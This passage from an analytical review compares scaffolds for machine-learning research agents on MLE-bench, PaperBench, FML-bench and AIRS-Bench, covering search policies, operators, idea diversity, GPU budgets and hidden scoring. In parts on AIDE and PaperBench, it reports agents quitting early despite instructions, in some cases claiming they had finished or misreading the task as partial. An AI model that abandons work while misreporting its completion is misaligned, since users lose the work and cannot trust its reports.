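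AIDE's submissions were better partly because its fixed loop didn't let the model stop early. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. A model that stops after training one simple classifier can easily produce a valid submission that earns no medal.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger model. On the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks, o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of attempts without AIDE and 36.4% with it. Valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, but that alone would have raised the medal rate only to about 11%. The medal increase is the largest scaffold effect in the early MLE-bench results, but a model without AIDE is easier to beat than a competing scaffold, and the comparison comes from AIDE's makers.

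The best agents now rarely fail to submit. Iris, the system in *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026), uses Claude Opus 4.6 and produces valid submissions on all 75 competitions in 12 hours.

### Uneven preparation

Chan and colleagues adapted all three scaffolds before testing them, but not equally. They rewrote parts of AIDE's prompts to stress the need for a valid submission file. They also made AIDE treat any script that failed to produce the file as broken, and take the file into account when picking its final answer. They gave MLAB a tool for checking its submission, clearer error messages and a new description of its finishing tool, with an instruction to use it only after exhausting every way to improve. For OpenHands, they changed only the container settings, giving it access to the GPU, the full disk and 100 GiB of memory on a machine with 440 GB.

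The two-to-one result therefore compares a version of AIDE fitted to the benchmark with a nearly standard OpenHands. Instructing OpenHands more strongly to keep working might have narrowed the gap, although MLAB received such an instruction and still tended to stop early. In slides for a conference talk, Chan and colleagues described scaffolds as "still immature" and warned that it is easy to underestimate a model's ability.

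The study also tested only one version of each scaffold. The later rerun of AIDE's design on better infrastructure scored about ten points higher, so the 8.7% and 16.9% results depend on more than the scaffold's design and the model. Only GPT-4o ran in all three scaffolds, so the study doesn't show whether o1-preview would have gained as much from switching to AIDE.

The choice of competitions matters too. In an earlier test on 16 competitions with tabular data, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in AIDE and in AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. On average, AIDE beat 51% of human entrants and AutoGPT beat 32%. AIDE also finished above the median human in half of the competitions. On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time of the earlier test beat the median human only about 10% of the time, and they concluded that their own competitions were harder. A scaffold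 comparison on easy tabular competitions is weak evidence about how scaffolds compare on brain scans or audio recordings.

Counting medals also adds noise. *MLE-World* (2026), which tests methods for predicting the outcome of machine learning experiments, compares standard AIDE with a variant called Fusion on MLE-bench tasks, with three runs per task. Standard AIDE won gold in 11.8% of runs and Fusion in 5.9%, a difference of three medals. But Fusion submitted valid solutions more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average percentile rank was 10.4 points higher. This problem affects the comparison of GPT-4o's scaffolds less, because AIDE also had a larger share of submissions above the human median (14.4% against 7.1% for OpenHands).

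### Longer runs and fresh starts

METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks, including fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to answer questions and speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with o1-preview overtook the experts' average score within six hours because it could write and test solutions much faster, but the experts then caught up.

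The results depended heavily on the task. On the kernel task, AIDE's final solution beat those of all nine experts, who had more time. AIDE did worse on tasks that had large codebases or where a single improvement took several steps. When the task was to build an agent for programming contests in Rust, AIDE kept making small local patches and found no new strategy. Jiang and colleagues attribute its slowing progress to its greedy search policy. This explanation fits how AIDE works, but a comparison with human experts cannot confirm it. Testing it would require running the same model under a different search policy.

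MLE-bench also reports results for longer runs and repeated attempts. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and raised the limit on the number of scripts tenfold. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. They also calculated that at least one of six separate 24-hour attempts would win a medal 17.0% of the time, about the same as o1-preview's rate with one attempt.

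Six attempts take 144 hours rather than 100, and the 17.0% relies on oracle selection, so it overstates what a user would get. Still, the difference suggests that AIDE with GPT-4o benefited more from starting over than from running longer. A new attempt begins with new drafts, while a long run may spend its remaining time refining one mediocre script.

Changing the number of GPUs made little difference. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU and 10.2% with two, both within the margin of error of the 8.7% it achieved with the standard hardware. In the logs that the researchers read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU.

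### Removing the option to stop

Agents may lose points by stopping early, so *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested the simple remedy of preventing them from doing so. Each agent had to reproduce the experiments in machine learning papers, 20 in all, from scratch and without the original code, with at most 12 hours per paper. Its score was the weighted share of requirements it met, as judged by another model, o3-mini.

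The main scaffold, BasicAgent, is a ReAct loop with a shell, a Python tool, a web browser, a file reader and a tool for ending the task. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently quit early, saying it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The models usually justified quitting by saying their instructions called for only a partial reproduction.

The second scaffold, IterativeAgent, has no tool for ending the task. Before each step, it also tells the model to take only the next step towards reproducing the paper. Three models ran in both:

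| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads o1 by 7.8 points in BasicAgent and trails it by 8.3 in IterativeAgent. The model–scaffold interaction is the sum of those two gaps, 16.1 points, which is larger than the change in either model's score between scaffolds.

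The reversal was spread across many papers. When IterativeAgent replaced BasicAgent, o1's average score rose on all 20 papers, though only slightly on two, while Claude's fell on 14. The gain for o3-mini is less reliable. More than a third of it comes from one paper, about a method of statistical inference, on which its average rose from 2% to 46%. Its three IterativeAgent runs on that paper scored 68%, 54% and 14%.

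The improvement was only in writing code, which also limits what it implies for open-ended research. Starace and colleagues graded separately whether the agent had written the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched the paper. With IterativeAgent, o1's score for writing code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for running the code went from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its score for matching results was zero with both scaffolds. The same change might have gained nothing on a Kaggle task, where only the final predictions count.

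The additional time also helped o1 little, raising its score only from 24.4% at 12 hours to 26.0% at 36. On the four papers where the researchers tracked its progress, it earned most of its score in the first hour. Three runs of each agent are also few for results this variable, but cost makes more runs difficult. Each 12-hour attempt at a paper with o1 in IterativeAgent cost about $400 in model usage, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before grading.

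IterativeAgent also removed the agent's option to end its run early and rewrote the prompts. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's reasoning models better than Claude, and that Claude might have stayed ahead of o1 if they had removed only that option from BasicAgent and kept its prompts. They did not report a test of that version, so the benefit of working longer cannot be separated from the effect of the prompts in their scores.

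## Does a cleverer search help, or better steps within it?

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues at Meta changed either AIDE's search policy or its operators (the prompted steps, such as draft and improve) while keeping the other fixed, to separate their effects.

The agents had 24 hours and one H200 GPU for each of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite. Most ran on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with 20 runs per task. Some also ran on OpenAI's o3, with 10 runs per task.

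### AIDE in a better environment

Before changing AIDE's design, Toledo and colleagues rebuilt it in their own software, AIRA-dojo, and ran it with o1-preview. It won medals in 45.9% of attempts, compared with 35.2% in the original MLE-bench results. The search policy and operators were still AIDE's, so they don't explain the gain of nearly eleven percentage points.

Much of the engineering dealt with failures unrelated to machine learning. Model providers slow down or limit requests under heavy load, so the team ran R1 on its own servers. In early experiments, agents broke their own Python installations by adding packages, so the team put each agent in a separate container. The team also made it possible to resume interrupted runs, because a machine in a large research cluster fails about once every 1,000 hours, and ten experiments with 100 agents each, at 24 hours per agent, take 24,000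 hours of computing.

They did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reliability and how much from the larger GPU. Either way, a new scaffold tested in AIRA-dojo could have looked about ten points better than the published AIDE result without having a better strategy.

### Changing the search policy

With R1, the rebuilt AIDE won medals in 39.8% of attempts. Toledo and colleagues replaced its greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search and kept AIDE's operators. They tried values of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 for the constant c, which sets the bonus for less-visited branches, and the medal rate barely changed. Evolutionary search with the same operators brought no gain either. Removing the summary of past attempts from AIDE's prompts also made almost no difference.

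They concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. A search policy only decides where the next step starts. If the model proposes the same few kinds of change from any starting point, sending it to a neglected branch helps little. Brilliantov and colleagues later found that search policy also had a very small effect when a coding agent carried out the steps.

The memory result is harder to interpret. A summary of every past attempt could help the model avoid repeating itself but also crowd its prompt, and the two effects might cancel out. AIDE's own summary added little in this test, but a better-designed memory could still help.

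### Changing the operators

The new AIRA operators differ from AIDE's in three main ways. They give the model a narrower memory. They also prompt it to keep the first attempts from a given script simple and make later ones progressively more complex, so that the agent doesn't build an elaborate combination of networks before a basic one works. Finally, they prompt reasoning models to think at length before writing code. On average, the models wrote about twice as many tokens as with AIDE's operators.

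With R1 and the same greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding Monte Carlo tree search brought it to about 47%. The paper's abstract gives a slightly different overall improvement, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

| Change | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE moved to AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 35.2 | 45.9 | 10.7 |
| AIRA operators instead of AIDE's, greedy policy | R1 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 5.7 |
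| Tree search instead of greedy, AIRA operators | R1 | 45.5 | about 47 | about 1.5 |
| More reasoning effort and further infrastructure work, greedy policy | o3 | 47.7 | 55.0 | 7.3 |

The gain from tree search is too small to distinguish from noise. In the later o3 test in the last row, which had 20 runs per task, the standard error was 1.5 points. If the R1 agents varied about as much, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be

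√2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points

The 5.7-point gain from the operators is therefore probably real, while the 1.5-point gain from tree search could easily be chance. Tree search also didn't consistently win more gold medals. With R1, the greedy agent won slightly more (27% against 25.7%), but with o3, tree search led by 2.2 points.

Some of the 5.7-point gain attributed to the operators may come from more thinking. Toledo and colleagues gave all agents equal hours but not equal tokens, and they changed the memory, the complexity instructions and the amount of thinking at the same time.

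The ranking also changed with time. Greedy and tree search with the AIRA operators differed noticeably after 3 hours, all the agents were about level after 10, and clear differences returned only after 19. In a 90-hour test with ten runs per task, AIDE's medal rate levelled off while both AIRA agents kept improving. Tree search began to decline at around 50 hours, while the greedy agent went on to reach about 53% before it declined too.

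### Picking the final solution

An agent with more time has more scripts to choose from, but it has to choose by validation score, which can be misleading. This may explain the surprising declines in the longer test. In AIDE's runs, the best validation score kept rising through the 24 hours, while the medal rate flattened and dipped slightly.

Toledo and colleagues measured the cost by letting some agents use the hidden test scores. When test scores decided only the final submission, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. When they also guided the search, the total gains over normal running were:

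| Agent | Gain from using test scores throughout (points) |
|---|---|
| Tree search, AIRA operators | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary search, AIRA operators | 12.4 |
| Greedy, AIRA operators | 15.0 |
| Greedy, AIDE operators | 16.6 |

A perfect final choice recovered the whole loss for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. Validation scores had therefore guided the tree and evolutionary searches well enough, and those agents went wrong only when they picked what to submit. The rest of the greedy agents' loss came from the search itself, probably because a greedy policy keeps building on the highest-scoring script, even if the score is a fluke.

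This selection gap is larger than the gain from the new operators or from tree search. But the better scripts were usually near the top of the agent's own list, and taking the best of the three with the highest validation scores gained about 10 points. Brilliantov and colleagues, citing the later AIRA₂ study, attribute part of the gap to unavoidable noise in the scores.

### Six strategies with the same model and editor

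Toledo and colleagues varied the parts of one family of scaffolds, whereas the May 2026 version of *FML-bench* compares six strategies from different families. All six use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and share the same code editor, experiment runner and scoring. Each has its own search policy, prompts and memory, so differences in their results cannot be attributed to the search policy alone.

The benchmark has 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, such as learning from very few labels or making a language model forget specific facts. Unlike a Kaggle competition, each task starts from working code in a public repository. The agent has 100 steps to improve that code. Each execution of the validation command counts as a step, but model calls for planning do not. Each of the six strategies was run three times on every task, for a total of 324 runs.

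The score divides the improvement by the full range of the task's metric:

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. On one image task, the baseline classifies 75.6% of pictures correctly. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so Autoresearch's average score of 0.069 on this task means it raised accuracy to about 82.5%.

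| Strategy | Search policy | Mean improvement | Pairwise wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 56.2 |
| Autoresearch | Hill-climbing | 0.192 | 56.2 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search | 0.178 | 49.4 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 52.8 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, one after another | 0.132 | 40.4 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4 |

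The last column gives the share of task-by-task comparisons that each strategy won, including those against a seventh strategy the researchers built later. The simplest and the most complex designs perform almost equally well. Monte Carlo tree search, which has the most theory behind it, ties for last on the mean and wins the fewest comparisons.

The variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.01 for these means. The difference between the top two is therefore meaningless, but their 0.06 lead over Monte Carlo tree search is larger than chance would normally produce on these tasks.

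About 80% of Autoresearch's lead over Monte Carlo tree search in mean score comes from two tasks. One is to train an image classifier without revealing which pictures were in its training data, where Autoresearch scored 0.575 and tree search 0.011. The other is to learn handwritten digits in stages without forgetting the earlier ones, where the scores were 0.375 and 0.072. On the other 16 tasks, Autoresearch averaged 0.157 and tree search 0.143. Tree search still did worse, losing most of its comparisons, but the gap on a typical task is much smaller than the gap between the overall means.

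Individual runs also differ widely. On the digit task, The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.727 in its best run and averaged 0.16 in the other two. Three of the tasks, including the forgetting task, have no natural worst score, so the researchers measure improvement from the baseline on these. Every strategy scores between 0.79 and 0.97 on the forgetting task, so the task adds about 0.05 to every mean and does little to show which strategy is best.

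### The cost of a shared editor

Using the same editor for every strategy makes the comparison fairer in one way, because no strategy can win just by having better editing software, but it may handicap some strategies more than others. The shared editor makes one model call per edit, has no tools, and cannot run the code to check for errors. Karpathy's original Autoresearch runs inside a coding agent, which can read other files and test a change before the timed experiment. The comparison also removed AIDE's own coding step and The AI Scientist's analysis of plots.

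*FML-bench* acknowledges that this may understate what each complete system can do. It could also change how they rank. The AI Scientist v2 made more changes to network structure than the other strategies, and only 73% of its steps produced a valid result, compared with 89% of AIDE's. An editor that tested its own code might get more of those changes to work, which would help The AI Scientist v2 more than AIDE. The study did not run the original systems, so the size of this effect is unknown.

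### Dense and sparse opportunities

*FML-bench* explains that a hill-climber can do as well as a four-stage tree search because each suits a different kind of task. On tasks with "dense" improvement opportunities, many small edits improve the score. A hill-climber can collect these gains one after another, while a broader search uses part of its budget to explore alternatives. On tasks with "sparse" opportunities, a hill-climber gets stuck because most edits fail and progress requires a different approach.

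To classify the tasks, they calculated an opportunity density for each run:

density = (sum of improvements) / (sum of relative distances)

Both sums cover only the steps that beat the baseline. Another neural network converts each version of the code into a list of numbers. A version's distance is how far its list is from the baseline's, divided by the greatest distance in the run. The researchers averaged the densities over all runs of each task and put the nine tasks with the highest averages in the dense group.

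Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks, with a mean improvement of 0.349. On the sparse tasks it scored 0.035 and came sixth of seven, while The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.067 and OpenEvolve 0.062. This fits the hypothesis, but the classification uses the same runs it is supposed to explain, so a task can look dense because the strategies happened to do well on it. The formula also doesn't measure how often an edit succeeds. Ten steps that each beat the baseline by 0.2 at a relative distance of 0.5 give a density of 2 / 5 = 0.4. If only one such step succeeds and the other 99 fail, the density is 0.2 / 0.5, which is also 0.4.

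A better test is to build an agent that uses the idea, and the researchers built one called AdaptiveSearch. It starts as a hill-climber. If its best validation score rises by no more than 0.025 over 50 steps, it switches permanently to exploring up to three branches in turn. Each branch starts from one of the best versions found so far, and its first idea must use a different mechanism from the first ideas of the other branches. AdaptiveSearch reached a mean improvement of 0.208 and came in the top two on both groups of tasks.

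That supports the hypothesis only weakly. The lead of 0.015 over The AI Scientist v2 is about the size of one standard error. The researchers also designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing the other strategies' results, and tested it on the same 18 tasks rather than on new ones, which would have been a fairer test. Its later stage uses a setting for each task that they calculated from the original 324 runs, an advantage the other strategies did not have.

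AdaptiveSearch also spends at least half its budget on hill-climbing, because it can switch only after 50 steps. On tasks where total gains are tiny, it will nearly always switch at the first opportunity, whether or not the search is stuck. One such task is recognising objects across photographs, drawings and clip art, where no strategy averaged a gain of more than 0.014.

### When the order reverses between models

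*FML-bench* compares all six strategies using only GPT-5.4. It compares models only on Autoresearch, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best final results, Claude Opus 4.6 improved fastest and GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens. These results don't show whether the strategies would rank differently with another model.

AIRS-Bench, from February 2026, provides some evidence that a cleverer search might help. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and three scaffolds on 20 tasks, with at least ten runs per task. The one-shot scaffold gives the model a single attempt at a complete solution, the greedy scaffold is a tree search in AIRA-dojo, and the third is a ReAct loop in MLGym, another research environment. Every run had one H200 GPU for 24 hours.

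With both GPT-4o and CWM, Meta's open-weight model for code, greedy search scored far higher than a single attempt. But ReAct scored higher than greedy search with CWM and lower with GPT-4o, so the better of the two scaffolds depended on the model. Being able to run code and try again helped more consistently than any particular way of organising the attempts.

However, greedy search and ReAct ran in different environments, with different prompts and tools. Lupidi and colleagues matched the time, hardware and access to pretrained networks, but the reversal may still come partly from how well each model handled each environment. Only about 59% of runs produced a valid submission, and failed runs counted as zero. A scaffold can therefore raise scores a lot just by helping a model produce a valid submission, although the agents that submitted most reliably did not always score best.

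The scoring method also affects the size of the gaps. Lupidi and colleagues first convert each score s into

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

so that going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. They then place it on their scale from 0 to 1. If the weakest valid result is 50% accuracy and the best published one is 90%, an agent with 80% scores 0.57. Without the conversion it would score 0.75. Gains close to the published record therefore count for more than early ones.

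Results above the published record were rare (1.6%), and most of them came from greedy search. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, greedy search with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 93.1% accuracy, above the published record of 90.5%. The agent trained two language models and a third, simpler model to combine their predictions. The published method used only one of those two kinds of language model.

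### Does it help to try different ideas?

Better operators may matter more than a better search policy, and they may be better because they produce a wider variety of ideas. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility with 11,000 runs on MLE-bench's 75 tasks, using six models with AIDE and AIRA scaffolds. The runs took 264,000 GPU-hours.

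They looked at the first drafts in each run, at most five, and recorded what kind of machine learning model the agent planned to train. They measured variety by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of drafts that use each kind. If all the drafts use the same kind, H is 0. If five drafts include two convolutional networks and one each of three other kinds, H is about 1.9. Five different kinds give 2.3, the maximum for five drafts.

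The scaffold clearly affected how varied the agents' first drafts were. With o3 in AIDE, two kinds of model, decision-tree ensembles and convolutional networks, made up 70% of the first drafts. With o3 in the greedy AIRA scaffold, the four most common kinds made up 68%. Agents with more varied drafts also won more medals.

That correlation is weak evidence that variety causes success, because the agents fell into two clusters. Those using o3 and the two gpt-oss models had more varied ideas (an average of 3.5 kinds in the first five drafts) and won more medals than those using Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM (2.8 kinds). The stronger models may have been better at both coming up with ideas and writing code.

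Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with two AIRA agents, one greedy and one using tree search, on the 22 Lite tasks, with R1 as the model and ten runs per task. They removed the request for different ideas and the instructions about complexity, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The share of tasks whose first five drafts used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points for the greedy agent and 8.4 for tree search.

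About half of the loss came from two tasks, converting written English and written Russian into the words a person would speak. The agents with less variety kept trying to train the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that worked. If those two tasks account for exactly half of the loss, the average loss on the other 20 tasks was about 4 points with greedy search and 5 with tree search.

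The experiment shows that pushing an agent towards similar ideas hurts its performance, but not that more variety than usual would help. Removing the complexity instructions may have caused some of the harm, because starting simple can be useful even if the ideas are alike. The researchers also tried to change variety by adjusting the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, but this had no effect on the medal rate.

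Variety may also account for a large part of the AIRA operators' gain over AIDE's. Removing the operators' variety features and asking for similar ideas lowered the greedy agent's performance by slightly more than the full set of operators had raised it above its level with AIDE's. The two figures are hard to compare directly, though, because the test asked for similar ideas instead of only removing the variety features.

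### An apparent conflict

*FML-bench* found no link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final score. The correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Meta study, because the two measured different things.

| | Ideation-diversity study | *FML-bench* |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Kinds of model planned | Groups of similar code |
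| When | First drafts, at most five | All valid steps, up to 100 |
| Starting point | No solution | Working baseline code |
| Models | Six, plus R1 in the experiment | GPT-5.4 |
| Did the researchers change variety? | Yes | No |

On a Kaggle task, the first drafts commit the agent to particular methods, so five drafts of an unworkable idea can ruin the run. An *FML-bench* agent, by contrast, starts with working code. Two versions with different code may also use the same basic method, and a small edit can introduce an important new idea.

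The correlation also combines all 18 tasks, and scores differ much more between tasks than between strategies. Every strategy scores high on the forgetting task and almost nothing on some others. The differences between tasks could hide a real benefit of variety within each task. *FML-bench* calculated the correlation separately for the dense and sparse tasks and found no significant link in either group, but each group still mixes nine very different tasks.

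An earlier version of *FML-bench*, from February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that agents with more varied code performed better on several of its eight tasks. It measured variety as the average distance between each version of the code and the centre of all the versions in the run. The May version includes the same measure under another name, but the measure's correlation with the final score is 0.094, which is not statistically significant.

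The change may be partly due to how the two versions pick the final solution. The February version used oracle selection, taking the best hidden test score from any step. This favours an agent whose attempts vary widely, because one lucky result is enough. The May version tests only the solution with the best validation score. It also has more tasks and different agents, which may explain some of the change.

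The Meta experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers deliberately changed how varied the ideas were. The clearest benefit of variety was that the agent had other methods to try when R1 could not get one to work. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as models get better at coding, though they think variety could still help agents explore more of the possible solutions. Repeating their experiment with a stronger model, on tasks that start from working code, would test both predictions.

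## What do several agents, more computing power and more reliable scoring each add?

Toledo and colleagues gave each agent one GPU and let it score its own scripts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed both in a follow-up from Meta, published in March 2026. Their system, AIRA₂, runs eight experiments at once and computes scores outside the agents, on data the agents never see. It also replaces single-prompt steps with small agents that can test their own code. The researchers removed these parts one at a time to estimate what each one adds.

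### How AIRA₂ works

A central program keeps all the solutions found so far, with their scores, in one shared population. There are eight workers, each with its own H200 GPU. Whenever a worker is free, the program sends it one solution to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. A long training run on one GPU therefore doesn't delay the other seven workers.

The program picks better solutions more often. In a population of N solutions, the chance of picking the one ranked r is

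p(r) = (N − r + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − j + 1)^(1/T)

where j runs over all the ranks. The researchers set T to 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. With four solutions, the terms are 1,024, 243, 32 and 1, so the program picks the best one 79% of the time. With 20 solutions, that falls to 26%. Because the formula uses only ranks, it works the same way for accuracies and for errors measured in dollars.

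Each worker is a ReAct agent that can explore the data, try a short training run and fix errors before it submits a solution. The workers don't send each other messages, but they build on each other's work through the population. In a competition on magnetic interactions between atoms, one worker gave a network a second quantity to predict, and the score got worse. The next step still started from that weaker solution, which a hill-climbing search would have discarded. The worker saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving, so it trained a larger network for longer and reached the bronze-medal range.

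For scoring, AIRA₂ splits the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agents train models on 80% of it. Another 10% is used to compute the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is used to choose which solution to submit. A separate container scores each solution, and the agents see the search score but not the labels used to compute it. The drawback is that the submitted solution is never trained on the reserved 20%.

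### Removing one part at a time

The researchers tested AIRA₂ on the 30-task subset of MLE-bench for 72 hours, planning three runs per task. The model was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview except in the last row of this table, which gives percentile ranks and their standard errors:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Difference from full system at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 | |
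| 4 GPUs | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 | −0.6 ± 4.9 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 | −15.0 ± 5.2 |
| No hidden scoring | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 | −15.0 ± 5.5 |
| No shared population | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 | −7.8 ± 4.9 |
| Single-turn steps instead of ReAct agents | 54.4 ± 3.7 | 68.6 ± 3.6 | 73.7 ± 3.6 | −3.2 ± 5.0 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.7 ± 3.5 | 81.5 ± 3.2 | 83.1 ± 3.2 | +9.7 ± 4.7 |

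The last column combines the two standard errors a and b as √(a² + b²), which treats the versions as independent samples. On that basis, a difference has to be about ten points to stand out from chance. The losses from using one GPU and from removing hidden scoring are clearly above that threshold, and the gain from the newer model is barely above it. The loss from removing the shared population is below the threshold at 24 hours (7.8 points) but above it at 72 hours (10.8 points). The effect of the ReAct agents is well within the noise at every time measured.

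These errors are probably too large for comparing versions, though, because they treat all the runs as one sample and so include the differences between easy and hard tasks. After 24 hours, the full system averaged the 100th percentile on a task about the stability of RNA vaccines and the 5th on one about locating smartphones. Every version was tested on the same 30 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison like Brilliantov and colleagues' would remove much of that variation. The shared population may therefore help at 24 hours too, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

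The paper's text also gives smaller gains from hidden scoring than its table does (13.0 points instead of 15.0 at 24 hours, and 18.4 instead of 19.7 at 72 hours). Uneven run counts may explain the difference. The medal rates for the version without hidden scoring are consistent with 101 runs, not 90, so some tasks probably count more than others in its average. Averaging each task's runs first would then give a different result. Even at 13.0 points, hidden scoring made more difference than anything else in the table except the extra GPUs.

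The advantage of ReAct agents over single-turn steps shrank from 5.5 points at 3 hours to 3.2 at 24 hours and 2.3 at 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that single-turn steps are slower but can eventually score as high. A ReAct agent can see an error and fix it within one step. With single-turn steps, the search passes the error message to a later step, so the same repair takes more attempts. The trend fits that explanation, but the uncertainty in the scores is large enough that it could also be chance.

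### Eight times the hardware

After 24 hours, eight GPUs led one GPU by 15 points, but they had used 192 GPU-hours rather than 24. When both used 24 GPU-hours, the lead was 3.1 points (59.9 for eight GPUs running for three hours, 56.8 for one GPU running for a day). It grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Most of the 15-point gap therefore comes from the extra computing power, and a smaller part from running the experiments in parallel.

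The researchers suggest that parallel workers help because several can try different changes to the same solution before anyone knows which change is best. The benefit is delayed because the eight workers spend their first GPU-hours building a varied population of solutions, while a single worker is already refining its own. For a user, the time saved may matter more than the higher score, since eight GPUs get through 144 GPU-hours in 18 hours and one GPU needs six days.

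To predict the best division of a budget, the researchers fitted a formula for the percentile rank P reached by N workers in t hours:

P = 100 g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631 t + 1) × log(4.854 N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, this gives 57 for one worker after 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8. For a total of C GPU-hours, the best number of workers is about √(2.631 C / 4.854). With 24 GPU-hours, the best choice is four workers for six hours, with a predicted rank of 61. Eight workers for three hours should reach 60, so the exact split matters little at that budget. Doubling the budget multiplies the best number of workers by only about 1.4. The formula also assumes that any agent would reach the 100th percentile with enough time, so it is unsafe to use far beyond 72 hours. On the smartphone task, the full system had reached only the 9th percentile by 72 hours.

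AIRA₂'s high scores also depend on its hardware. On one GPU, it reached a percentile rank of 56.8, below the published one-GPU results of two other scaffolds using the same model, FM-Agent 2.0 (69.6) and MLEvolve (64.1). But those two scaffolds could train on all the labelled data, and they ran in different environments from AIRA₂. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AIRA₂ for large amounts of computing power and that it may not be the best choice for one GPU. The older AIRA-dojo reached only 39.5 with the same model, so the new design seems to have added something beyond GPUs.

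### Eight agents working alone

More GPUs helped much less when the workers could not build on earlier solutions. In the version without a shared population, eight workers wrote solutions from scratch for 72 hours, and the system submitted the one with the best hidden validation score. Its score rose quickly at first, then levelled off at 65.2. One GPU with the evolving population ended at 63.5, so the other seven GPUs made progress faster but barely improved the final result.

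This test removed communication between workers, but it also made each worker forget its own previous attempts after every submission. The single-GPU agent could keep improving its best solution for three days, while each of the eight workers kept starting again. A fairer test of communication would run eight separate searches, each with its own population, and submit the best result. The study shows that agents need to build on earlier work, but it doesn't show that they need to share that work with each other.

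### Noise or overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues had found a large selection gap and medal rates that eventually fell in long runs. Earlier work called this overfitting. After enough attempts, the agent finds a solution that scores well on the validation data by chance but does worse on new data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the main cause was inconsistent scoring. When each script splits the data and calculates its own score, a script can rank first because of an easy split or a bug. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the two tied. The agent's script stored the true outcomes as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible outcomes, so the function returned an error of zero for any predictions. No correctly scored solution could beat that, so the search would have kept the broken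 script as its best result for the rest of the run.

They tested the two explanations in three steps. First, they let the agents score themselves, and performance peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier studies. Next, they switched to hidden scoring, and the percentile rank kept rising through 72 hours. Finally, they compared two ways of picking the submission, one using the data that had guided the search and the other using data the search had not used. If the search had overfitted, the first method should have done clearly worse, but the difference was marginal. A perfect choice based on test scores would have gained only about four more percentile points.

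This is good evidence that fixing the scoring prevents the decline. It is weaker evidence about what caused the decline, because hidden scoring fixes the data split, removes bugs in the agents' scoring code and stops the agents from seeing the labels, all at once. Agents that can't see the labels have less opportunity to overfit to them, so overfitting could still have caused some of the earlier decline. The researchers expect that true overfitting may become a problem with larger budgets.

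Without hidden scoring, 30.7% of runs won gold at 24 hours, almost the same as the full system's 32.2%, but the average percentile rank was 15 points lower. Self-scoring apparently did little harm to the best runs but ruined a number of others, which is what bugs like the one in the chatbot competition would do.

Ordinary random error has a milder effect. When an agent picks the highest of many noisy scores, it tends to pick one that was partly lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the expected overstatement, leaving aside errors common to all candidates:

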